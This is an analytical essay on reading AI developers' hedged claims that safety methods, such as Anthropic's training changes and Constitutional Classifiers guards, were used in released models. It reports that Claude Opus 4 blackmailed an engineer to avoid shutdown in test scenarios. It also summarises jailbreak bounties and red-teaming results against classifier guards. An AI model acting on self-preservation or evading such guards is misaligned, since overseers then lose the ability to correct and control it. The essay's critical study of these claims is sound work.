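# How to read AI developers' hedged claims that a safety method was used in released models

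## What a claim of use says and what it leaves out

When AI companies publish safety research, they often include a sentence linking it to their products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe safety research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and write that "we have significantly updated our safety training using methods discussed in this post." This is a claim of use, a developer's statement that it applied a named method to a released model (one that the public or customers can use) or to the system around it. The claim is also hedged, meaning that a word or phrase in it weakens or blurs what it commits its author to. The post discusses several methods, and "methods discussed in this post" doesn't identify which ones Anthropic used.

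Hedging of this kind is common and often honest. If a product contains a modified method, "a version of" is the more accurate wording. But the hedge can leave readers unsure whether the method has any effect in the model they are using. That depends partly on how the model was made, since developers can apply a safety method at several stages.

### Where a method can enter

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Much of a model's ability comes from this stage. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes GPT-4's exam results mainly to pretraining and reports that later training made little difference to them. A safety method used in pretraining usually changes the documents. OpenAI removed text from GPT-4's pretraining data that its classifiers and a word list flagged as inappropriate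 erotic content. The company disclosed this in GPT-4's system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, safeguards and, in part, its training. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), a scorecard of how much the company discloses about GPT-4, quotes the passage.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer writes or generates example answers and trains the model to imitate them. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of answers that decline to explain how to build a bomb. Kutasov and colleagues used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice.

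In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, which is a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, but they can also come from an AI system that judges answers against written principles. A safety method may change the scores, the principles or the tasks. Kutasov and colleagues changed the tasks by adding descriptions of software tools to exercises in refusing harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its behavior in their tests improved faster.

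The developer places guards and monitoring around the finished model, which do not change the model itself. A classifier guard is a separate model that reads prompts or answers and can block harmful ones. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal states instead of its text. Human reviewers may look at what these systems flag.

The stage matters because methods used at different stages fail in different ways. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples in later fine-tuning can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse. Filtering the pretraining data does not help if a user pastes the missing knowledge into the prompt. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of a model, so a true claim about a probe on last year's model does not carry over to this year's.

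The boundaries between the four stages are not always clear. One method in *Teaching Claude Why* is to train a model on AI-written documents about the values Anthropic wants it to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. These texts resemble pretraining data, but in the experiments the model was trained on them after pretraining and before it learned from chat transcripts. Someone who knows only that Anthropic used the documents "in training" could easily assign them to the wrong stage.

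### Five facts

Outsiders have found it hard to match published methods to products. After GPT-4 appeared, a LessWrong user posted a question, *Current AI safety techniques?*, that grouped methods into those applied before training, before deployment, and during deployment, and tried to list what OpenAI and Anthropic did in practice. Some entries were easy. OpenAI had called reinforcement learning from human feedback its main technique for aligning its deployed models, and the user recorded that Anthropic used Constitutional AI, in which an AI system applies written principles to give a model feedback during training. The user was less sure about other methods. An Anthropic essay mentioned automated red-teaming (machine-generated attempts to provoke bad behavior) and debate between models, which the user could list only "at least as research topics". A 2022 Anthropic paper used red-teaming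 to create data for reinforcement learning, but the user wrote that "it's not clear whether they use this technique in practice."

Industry surveys do not always show whether a method was used in a released model. The Frontier Model Forum describes the subject of its survey as safeguards "being employed or researched" by its members, a phrase that covers both safeguards applied to every conversation and those tested only in experiments.

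A complete claim of use would answer five questions:

1. Which method did the developer apply, and in what form?
2. In which released models?
3. At which stage?
4. In what amount?
5. With what measured effect on those models?

The opening sentence from Kutasov and colleagues doesn't fully answer any of these questions, but the rest of their post fills in a good deal. They write that they applied their techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward. As for the stage, they say they align Claude with documents in the style of pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning on high-quality answers, and a varied set of reinforcement learning tasks. They also say that three broad findings underlie most of the changes to Claude's safety training data between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5: demonstrations of good behavior are not enough, documents teach principles well, and variety matters. This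 only partly answers the first question, because a finding can shape a dataset in many ways.

The researchers report how much training data they used in their experiments, but not how much went into the released models. In the experiments, about 30 million tokens (word fragments) of conversations in which the model declined to misbehave cut the rate of misbehavior in test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Conversations in which the model also explained its values brought the rate to about 3%, and just 3 million tokens of the ethical-advice conversations did equally well. A reader cannot tell whether Opus 4.5 received 3 million tokens of such data or a hundred times as much. Similarly, OpenAI's description of its rule-based rewards as "part of our safety stack" doesn't specify how much it used them.

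Claims of use need the most careful reading on the question of how much a method helped. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the same post, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on a test in which earlier models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 had done so in up to 96% of trials. These perfect scores cannot all be credited to the recommended methods alone. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic trained at least one of the models with a perfect score, Haiku 4.5, on scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 was trained the same way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn against relying on this approach. They say that the later models also had "more prosaic improvements"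 to data, tasks and rewards, so those models' scores reflect all the changes together. To isolate the effect of one method, Anthropic would have to run an ablation on a released model, removing that method and measuring what changed. The post reports ablations only on experimental models.

### What a sentence states and what it suggests

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of why readers take more from a sentence than it states. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate and draw conclusions from that expectation. One rule they rely on is the maxim of quantity: "Make your contribution as informative as is required." A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

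When a speaker gives less information than the listener needs, the listener looks for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* uses the example "Some athletes smoke." Most listeners will conclude that not all athletes smoke, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. If the speaker was answering someone who wanted to know whether all athletes smoke, the listener may conclude instead that the speaker does not know. Conclusions that a listener naturally infers but the speaker does not state are called implicatures. Grice points out that an implicature can be false even when the statement is true.

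Two of Grice's other examples show how a claim of use can lead readers to opposite conclusions. In one, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The driver assumes that the garage is open, since the remark would otherwise be pointless. *Teaching Claude Why* puts its claim of use before many reports of falling misbehavior rates, so readers may similarly assume that the methods with the best results are the ones used in Claude, and that they work there as they did in the experiments. In the other example, someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and hears "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is too vague to be useful, so the traveler concludes that the speaker knows nothing more exact. The same reasoning about the phrase "methods discussed in this post" suggests that the authors could not be more exact, or preferred not to be. This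 cautious inference is harder to draw than the generous one because it requires readers to think of the more specific sentence that the authors could have written.

Readers also have reason to trust the generous inference less in a company's publications than in the roadside example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) observes that Grice concentrated on cases in which speaker and listener share a goal and both know it. The passer-by wants the driver to find petrol, but a developer is writing for researchers, customers, competitors and officials at once, and has its own aims, such as looking responsible and keeping its methods from competitors.

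Speakers can cancel an implicature by adding a few words, such as "but I don't know whether it's open." Developers do this too, but often many pages after the claim, where a reader who stops at the introduction won't see it. In their limitations section, Kutasov and colleagues say they experimented mostly on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and lack systematic evidence about how the methods behave at larger scale.

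It is safer to start with the weakest true reading, which is the least that could have happened for the sentence to be literally true. For the opening sentence, this is roughly that Anthropic changed its safety training after Claude 4, that the change as a whole was significant, and that more than one method from the post played some part in it. "Significantly" describes the update, so the methods' own share might be small. The post also discusses training on near-copies of the test, and the sentence alone would be true even if that were one of the methods it refers to.

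The weakest true reading of the claim gives a minimum, not an estimate of what happened. In this case, actual use was almost certainly well above that minimum, since the later statement about Opus 4.5 and its successors rules out the least flattering possibilities. But any conclusion beyond the minimum should rest on something the developer wrote or someone measured, not on the announcement's tone.

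### Why developers hedge

The reasons developers give most openly for withholding details are trade secrecy and security. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI disclosed that it had pretrained the model and then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It withheld further details about the architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Stanford CRFM gave the company zero for disclosure of data size, data sources and computing power, but credited it for naming the stages of development.

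Grice would have called OpenAI's refusal to give details "opting out", as when a speaker says their lips are sealed. It frustrates readers but hardly misleads them, because they know that something is missing. Despite its secrecy, OpenAI did describe its filter for erotic text, naming the method, the model and the stage. Security is a stronger reason to withhold a guard's inner details than to withhold which models have it, because an attacker who knows exactly what a classifier looks for can word a request to avoid detection.

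Some authors hedge because they know only their own part of the work. The people who invent a method may hand it to another team and never see the final training run, so they can honestly claim only that "a version of our method" was used. This is Grice's South of France case, in which the speaker lacks the evidence to say more. Even official documents get such details wrong. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected a statement that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. It had also used material from the public test set. The changelog doesn't explain the error, and the scores came from a separate set of puzzles. Still, seeing such a mistake gives authors good reason to be vague about details they cannot check.

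A developer may also hedge because the method used in production differs from the one tested in research. Anthropic ran one experiment using a "scaled-down version" of its training process on a small model. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their tests of training data with supervised fine-tuning because it is quicker to repeat, and report that they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects. Whatever Anthropic used to train Claude probably differs from what the charts describe, so the hedged sentence is more accurate than an unqualified "we use this method."

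Publicity is one reason to claim use, since linking research to a famous product makes the research look more important and the product look safer. Legal caution may make the wording even vaguer.

How much a reader can learn from a hedge depends on the motive behind it. A hedge is most informative when it reflects the limits of the author's knowledge or a real change to the method, because it then shows where the evidence ends or that the published results may not transfer. Readers can infer little from a hedge motivated by secrecy or security, since a developer might conceal a decisive method as readily as a trivial one. A hedge motivated by publicity is weak evidence against the stronger claim, because an author who wanted to impress would have made that claim if the facts allowed it. This inference holds only where secrecy cannot explain the silence equally well.

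Readers can seldom tell why a claim is vague, but they can compare it with the precise claims around it. Kutasov and colleagues name the only two released models that Anthropic trained on imitations of the test, a practice that might have embarrassed the company. They evidently had access to records of which data went into which models, and permission to publish some of that information. For the methods they recommend, they name the first model and then write "every production model" after it, with no quantities. They probably knew the quantities. It is plausible that they kept them secret, or that the mixture changed from model to model and no single figure would have been true.

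## Collecting every wording of the claim and comparing them

Developers usually describe the same piece of work more than once. Researchers write a paper, the company publishes an announcement for a wider audience, and the staff who release a model write its system card. These descriptions rarely match word for word, and a detail missing from one often turns up in another. The first step in reading a claim of use is therefore to collect them:

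1. Gather the paper's abstract, body and appendices, the announcement, and any system cards and risk reports for the models concerned.
2. Date each document, and separately date the events it describes.
3. Copy out the verbs, the models named, and the numbers with their units and baselines.
4. Where the wordings differ, rely on the more specific one.

The fourth rule works because a specific wording usually implies the vague one, but not the reverse. Someone who ran a trial of a system can truthfully write "we ran it" or "we ran a trial of it." A reader who sees both should conclude that it was a trial. Specific statements can still be wrong, as Anthropic's corrected statement about the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was, so the rule gives the best reading but not a certain one.

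### Two accounts of one month

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a new classifier guard. They designed the guard to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They were mainly concerned with requests for help making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The guard has two stages. An activation probe scores each exchange while Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a second model reads the question and answer together. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 55% and the second model 45%. In the researchers' test on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

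Anthropic also published an announcement for general readers, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Between them, the two documents describe the 0.05% result in four ways:

| Where | What the figure measures | Model and period |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, abstract | "refusal rate on production traffic" | Not given |
| Paper, section 6 | "flag rate" in "a shadow deployment on production traffic" | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 |
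| Paper, appendix A | "refusal rates on production traffic" | "the first week after deployment" |
| Announcement | "refusal rate" on "harmless queries" | "one month of deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic" |

Section 6 and the announcement give the same figure, model and length of time, but they differ on whether the system flagged or refused queries, and the word "shadow" appears only in section 6.

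### What a shadow deployment measures

In a shadow deployment, a developer runs a system on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. After Claude answers a user's question, the new guard scores the exchange. If the score is high enough, the guard logs a flag, and the user still receives the answer. Cunningham and colleagues define their flag rate as "the proportion of queries refused", but in a shadow deployment this can only mean the proportion that the guard would have refused if Anthropic had let it block answers.

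An older guard probably did block some Sonnet 4.5 users' requests that December. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Sonnet 4.5 among the models under its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards that includes live classifiers. Running the new guard silently beside the old one was a sensible way to find out how often it would interrupt users before letting it do so.

The flag rate is a good but imperfect estimate of what would happen in live use. People often rephrase a refused question and try again, which can produce more refusals. If the older guard cuts an answer short, the new guard has less text to judge. The rate also depends on where the developer sets the threshold, so a low rate means little unless the guard also catches harmful requests.

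The evidence that the guard blocks people came from a separate exercise. Anthropic gave outside testers access to a model behind the new guard and offered them up to $35,000 for getting past it. After an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, one attack had drawn detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and none had succeeded on all eight. The people the guard blocked in this exercise were testers trying to defeat it.

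Even in live use, a flag may not lead to a refusal. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a wide range of biology questions to the later model Claude Fable 5 cause the system to switch the user to Claude Opus 4.8. Comparing guards across models therefore requires knowing what each one does after a flag.

### Looking for an innocent explanation

The two accounts may differ only because the announcement shortened "shadow deployment" to "deployment", dropping a technical word that most readers wouldn't know. Engineers consider a shadow deployment one kind of deployment, and the dates fit, since December 1 to January 1 is one month. "Deployment" would then be loosely true, although many readers will picture a guard that was turning requests away.

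It is very unlikely that Anthropic instead switched the guard on after the shadow run and measured the rate again. The announcement introduces the January paper as new, and a month of live use that began after January 1 would have ended too late to be included in it.

Parts of the paper do suggest live use. In section 6, Cunningham and colleagues write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5." The phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic researchers had already used it to describe an experiment. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote that the first generation of classifiers "are used to guard" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also described the unguarded model as the most common arrangement then in use. In both papers, the phrase may simply identify which model the researchers paired with the guard.

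Appendix A is harder to reconcile with section 6. There the researchers say they evaluated all four designs in the paper "through both deployment and human red-teaming", and that the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment. Section 6 covers a month. Perhaps the earlier designs went live and the researchers wrote the caption with those in mind, or perhaps they count a shadow run as deployment here too. Section 6 is still more specific because it gives exact dates and names the type of deployment, but the appendix is a good reason not to insist that the new guard never refused a customer.

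### Did the guard go live later?

In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic stated directly that it was using live guards: "We implement real-time classifier guards trained to block uses of concern." The announcement of the new guard has no equivalent sentence. Anthropic does write there that the probe "screens all traffic", but only when explaining how the design works.

Later, in the February risk report, Anthropic describes its live guards as "based on Constitutional Classifiers", with a link to the 2025 paper. It says it has altered them repeatedly to make them more robust and cheaper, and that it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying a significant change. The testing of the new guard looks like one of these bounties.

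In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic reports bounties against "3 generations of production classifiers" between April and September but doesn't identify their designs. It also promises safeguards at least as robust as "our initial Constitutional Classifiers", a standard that either the old design or the new one could meet.

System cards often refer readers to other documents. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it released the model under ASL-3 and refers readers to its earlier report on activating those protections. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it is deploying the model with "the same biological safeguards" as an earlier model. Anthropic published another risk report in August, but thezvi found in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new report's discussion of classifiers mostly repeated previous reports.

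Anthropic probably deployed some form of the new design in 2026. It used far less compute than the previous guard, and Anthropic had already tested it heavily. The company also has a security reason not to announce which design protects which model. But this conclusion is an inference from Anthropic's incentives and habits, and readers should label it as one. A later launch also wouldn't change what the 0.05% figure measured in December.

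Even if a system card confirmed that the guard was live, the reader would still need to know which traffic it covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that its blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models on those platforms. Anthropic also deliberately exempts some customers, including a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. Section 6 of the paper doesn't specify whether "production traffic" includes such users, who may be especially likely to ask questions that a biology classifier would flag.

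### "Production-grade" and "production-ready"

Anthropic calls the new guard "production-grade" in both the paper and the announcement. The term suggests that a system is accurate, fast and cheap enough to serve real customers, but not that it is serving them.

A developer who calls a system "production-ready" isn't claiming that it is in use. The phrase may even suggest that the system is not yet in use, since people don't usually call something ready once it has started. "In production" does claim live use. "Production classifiers", the wording in Anthropic's roadmap, comes close to that claim because it most naturally refers to classifiers that are running.

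Cunningham and colleagues have evidence that the guard is "production-grade" in quality. They measured its flag rate and workload on real traffic, and paid people to attack it. They also use the term as a name for the final design, to distinguish it from the three others in the paper. Readers who see that name in a table or headline could easily take it to mean that the system runs in production.

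### A cost "if applied to" another model

At the start of the announcement, Anthropic puts the guard's additional compute at "just ~1%". Near the end, it gives the figure as roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic." The second wording shows that the figure is a projection for Opus 4.0, while the shadow deployment ran on Sonnet 4.5.

A guard's overhead is the cost of running it divided by the cost of running the model it protects, so the same guard has a lower percentage overhead on a more expensive model. Anthropic's Opus models generally cost more to use than its Sonnet models, so the overhead on Sonnet 4.5 was probably higher than 1%. The announcement compares the new figure with a 23.7% overhead for the first generation, but Sharma and colleagues estimated the 23.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

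The projection is still plausible. Cunningham and colleagues put the new guard's compute overhead at 3.5% of their previous system's. If the previous system added 23.7%, the new one would add about 0.8%.

The paper's claimed 40-fold saving is relative to an intermediate design that cost 50% more than the previous system. Compared with the previous system itself, the saving is about 29-fold.

### An 87% drop from what?

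The announcement describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The arithmetic is correct, since (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.38 = 0.868, but the 0.38% and 0.05% figures measure different things.

The 0.38% comes from Sharma and colleagues, who tested a chemical-weapons version of the first-generation guard on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The guarded model's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the same model without a guard. If the unguarded model had refused 3% of conversations, for example, the guarded model would have refused 3.38%. The difference is about 19 conversations out of 5,000, few enough for chance to matter.

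Anthropic correctly calls the 0.38% an increase early in the announcement but later treats it as a refusal rate when calculating the drop. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the two figures directly, so the mismatch didn't begin with the announcement. It can grow as others repeat the number. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* presents the 0.38% as a false positive rate, "meaning roughly 1 in 260 legitimate queries got incorrectly flagged."

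The mismatch makes the new guard look worse in one way and better in another. Its 0.05% includes queries that Claude would have refused without any guard, and presumably some that really were harmful, so the rate of extra refusals on harmless queries, which the announcement seems to describe, would be about 0.05% at most. The difference in units makes the guard look better. Sharma and colleagues sampled whole conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. A conversation can contain many queries, so a guard that interrupts the same number of conversations will have a lower rate when researchers count by query.

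Cunningham and colleagues give a closer comparison elsewhere in their paper. The new guard had a refusal rate of 0.050% on production traffic, 32% lower than the 0.073% for their own implementation of the previous system. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run than the new guard, and testers found serious weaknesses in them at a higher rate.

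Anthropic could have chosen a more flattering baseline. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved methods to a different set of rules, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. Measured from that rate, the drop would have been 97%. The drop can be reported as 32% or 97% depending on the baseline, which is a reason to quote the measured rates instead.

An average rate also doesn't show who gets flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biology student could be flagged much more often than once in 2,000 queries, while most other users would never be flagged.

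### A conservative restatement

Using the most specific wording for each part of the claim, a reader could restate it like this:

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran a new two-stage classifier guard in shadow mode on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The guard flagged about 0.05% of queries, compared with a refusal rate of 0.073% for Anthropic's implementation of its previous system. Anthropic estimates that the new guard would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The company uses live classifiers on its most capable models and has changed them repeatedly, but its descriptions from February and October 2026 don't establish whether any of those classifiers uses this design.

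## "A version of" and "based on": which method was used

A published safety method usually has several parts, and engineers can change any of them before putting the method into a product. They may use a smaller model, rewrite the rules, or drop a step that costs too much. If the developer then writes that the product uses "a version of" the method, the sentence is true, but readers can't tell which parts the engineers kept or whether the published results still apply, because those results may have come from a part the engineers changed.

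A reader can test such a claim in three steps:

1. List the parts that define the published method.
2. Mark each part as kept, changed or unknown in the released system.
3. For each part that was not clearly kept, ask whether the published results depended on it.

The first step takes some judgment, because a system can often be called by a method's name without having all the parts that produced the method's results. Sharma and colleagues define Constitutional Classifiers as safeguards trained on synthetic data that language models generate from a constitution, a set of written rules about permitted and restricted content. A safeguard needs only the constitution and the synthetic data to fit this definition, and Anthropic kept the name for Constitutional Classifiers++ even after adding an activation probe.

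To build the systems they tested, Sharma and colleagues also translated and reworded the synthetic examples, disguised some of them as jailbreaks, and mixed in ordinary harmless text. They then trained two language models, one to read the user's prompt and one to read the answer as it appeared, and chose the score at which each would block.

Ablations help with the third step. When Sharma and colleagues added examples generated from rules about harmless content, the classifiers became more than 40% more robust. Larger classifiers and more training data also helped. But some parts were dispensable. The researchers trained an early system partly on machine-written attacks, then left these out of a later one because the supposedly harmless examples among them looked too much like harmful ones.

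### Several systems under one name

The 2025 paper is mainly about two systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past it, and 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that answered all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first, and they describe the refusal rate as impractically high.

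They then built an updated version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a new constitution that covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts instead of human attackers. The guard cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. This is the system that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute by 23.7%.

Only two adjectives in the abstract indicate the switch, and readers can easily miss them. The red-teamers attacked an "early" system, and the automated tests used "enhanced" classifiers. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* gives the updated version's results and then introduces the human testing with "To further test constitutional classifiers". A reader would conclude that one system had withstood thousands of hours of attacks while refusing almost no extra requests, but the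 paper describes no such system.

Sharma and colleagues did partly connect the two. They applied their improved methods to the prototype's constitution and replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. Fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype, and the refusal rate was far lower. The researchers warn that these results may not be fully representative, because the red-teamers had written the prompts to beat the prototype and had no chance to adapt to its replacement.

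The safeguards did worse in a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic invited anyone to try to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. In an update to their announcement, Sharma and colleagues report that 339 people got past at least the first question, after roughly 3,700 hours of combined effort. Four got the model to answer all eight, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across the forbidden questions.

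In May 2025, Anthropic opened another contest, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Participants would attack "an updated version" of the system that had not yet been deployed and now guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had already used "updated version" for the chemical-weapons system in its February announcement, so within about three months the phrase had referred to two different safeguards.

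Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with live guards. The main evidence belongs to the different systems as follows:

| System | Weapons covered | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of human attacks; about 44% of traffic refused |
| Updated version in the paper | Chemical | 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks succeeded; refusals up 0.38 points; 23.7% more compute |
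| Public demonstration | Chemical | One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 guards | Biological at first | Automated tests and a bug bounty before release; no published refusal rate or compute figure |

### The guards on Claude Opus 4

In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company describes the Opus 4 guards as "based on Constitutional Classifiers" and explains how it built them. A second document from the same month, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adds some details about size and thresholds. Together they allow a reader to mark most of the parts:

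| Part of the published method | Status in the Opus 4 guards |
|---|---|
| Written constitution | Kept, with new content |
| Synthetic prompts and answers generated from it | Kept |
| Fine-tuned language models that read both prompts and answers | Kept, but smaller than in the systems that people had attacked |
| Blocking thresholds | Changed to flag fewer harmless requests |
| Translated, reworded and disguised examples | Unknown |
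| Pool of ordinary harmless text | Unknown |

The new constitution sorts uses of the model into three groups instead of two. Anthropic added a middle group, between prohibited and clearly permissible uses, for uses that might be permissible but are relevant to the threats it worries about. A question about growing a virus for vaccine research could plausibly fall into this group.

The Opus 4 guards keep both defining parts, so they are Constitutional Classifiers by the paper's own definition, and "based on" understates this. Anthropic also used stronger wording in its launch announcement, where it wrote, "We have implemented Constitutional Classifiers." A later Anthropic help page, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, says the newer model's safety measures "use Constitutional Classifiers". The different wordings are consistent about which method Anthropic used.

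They do conflict on what the guards covered. The launch announcement describes guards against all four kinds of weapons, but Anthropic says in a footnote to the activation report that the guards initially focused "exclusively on biological weapons". The footnote is the better guide because it is more specific. The paper's best-known figures on the drawbacks of guards therefore come from a guard against a different kind of weapon. The 0.38-point increase measures how often a chemical-weapons guard interrupted people, and is weak evidence of how often a biological-weapons guard would.

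Anthropic was already offering some customers exemptions from certain classifier actions. To qualify, an organization needed an established relationship with the company and had to pass checks on its legitimacy, security and past conduct.

Anthropic describes the deployed guards' false positives and additional compute without giving numbers. It says it reduced false positives "significantly from the research to the production phase" and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It calls the additional compute "moderate", based on testing before production. The public version of the safeguards report is redacted, so Anthropic may have recorded exact figures internally.

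Later, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the news site CyberScoop quoted the company as saying that it had cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers, and twofold since Opus 4. This implies that Opus 4 launched with about a fifth of the original rate, but readers have to guess what the original rate was. Opus 4's rate would be about 0.08% if the original was the updated version's 0.38%, or about 9% if it was the prototype's 44%. The lower figure fits much better with Anthropic's expectation of a narrow effect.

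### Whether the results carried over

In the safeguards report, Anthropic warns before presenting the results of the public demonstration that "these classifiers are not the classifiers deployed in production", although it developed both with a similar method. After the results, it adds that there is "no guarantee" that the deployed system is equally robust, because the deployed classifiers are smaller and Anthropic set a lower target for false positives.

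The original paper's experiments suggest that both changes would weaken a guard if nothing else changed. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that larger ones were consistently more robust. Raising the blocking threshold to avoid false positives also lets more attacks through.

The change of topic also matters. In the prototype's red-teaming, only four reports included a successful answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 included one to the easiest. Anthropic cites this variation as another reason for caution, since questions about biological weapons could be easier to get answered than those tested.

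Other changes could have made the guard stronger, so Anthropic needed to test the new system as a whole. It ran a release candidate, a nearly final version, against attacks written during an earlier bug bounty. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. In a separate test, the release candidate blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions.

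These good results are better evidence about Opus 4 than the 3,000 hours people spent attacking the prototype, but they leave some doubt about how the new guard would do against determined people. Attackers in the earlier bounty wrote their prompts to beat an earlier system, so replaying those prompts favors any new guard that nobody has studied yet. Automated disguises have a similar limit, since a program applies known tricks and doesn't look for a new weakness after each failure.

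People also attacked classifiers closer to the released ones. Anthropic describes the May contest on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a test of the classifiers it was preparing for Opus 4. That contest and other testing found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks", and Anthropic says it identified ways to fix the weaknesses. Anthropic does not report how many hours the testers spent, so readers cannot compare this result with the prototype's.

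### "A variant of", "similar to" and "inspired by"

In ordinary English, "a version of" and "a variant of" both suggest that the result is still the same method, though "a variant of" puts more stress on the difference. "Based on" means that the developer started from the method but may have changed it a lot. "Similar to" means that the two methods resemble each other, and "inspired by" means only that the idea came from the named method. Developers don't use these phrases consistently, as the descriptions of the Opus 4 guards show, so the wording is only a first clue to which method was used.

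Constitutional AI, the training method from which Constitutional Classifiers took the idea of a constitution, provides examples of several of these phrases. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. In the first, a model answers harmful prompts, criticizes its own answers according to a written principle, and revises them. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the revised answers. In the second stage, a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and the researchers use these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. People label answers for helpfulness but not for harmfulness.

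In *Claude's Character* (2024), Anthropic says it trained Claude 3 to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness using "a 'character' variant of our Constitutional AI training". Claude wrote messages that a user might send, produced several answers to each, and ranked the answers by how well they matched a list of traits. Anthropic then trained a reward model on the rankings. This is recognizably the second stage of Constitutional AI, with traits in place of principles and Claude's own messages in place of harmful prompts. The description doesn't mention the first stage, in which the model critiques and revises its answers, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic used it.

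Anthropic accurately calls this a "variant", explains what it changed, and names the first released model that received the training. It is much less definite about the effect, suggesting only that character training might partly explain why many people found Claude 3 more engaging.

"Similar to" can connect methods that work at different stages. In the February 2025 announcement, Sharma and colleagues say that Constitutional Classifiers rest on "a similar process to Constitutional AI". Both use written principles to produce training data. But Constitutional AI changes the model that answers the user, while Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that can block the answer, so evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does. Anthropic researchers also call their experimental training on AI-written documents "similar to" a method from their own earlier work, but there they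 are describing an experiment, not a released model.

Google's wording is the weakest. In its first technical report on the Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), Google says it created some of its safety training data with a recipe "loosely inspired from Constitutional AI". Read literally, this would be true even if Google's engineers had borrowed only one idea from Anthropic's paper.

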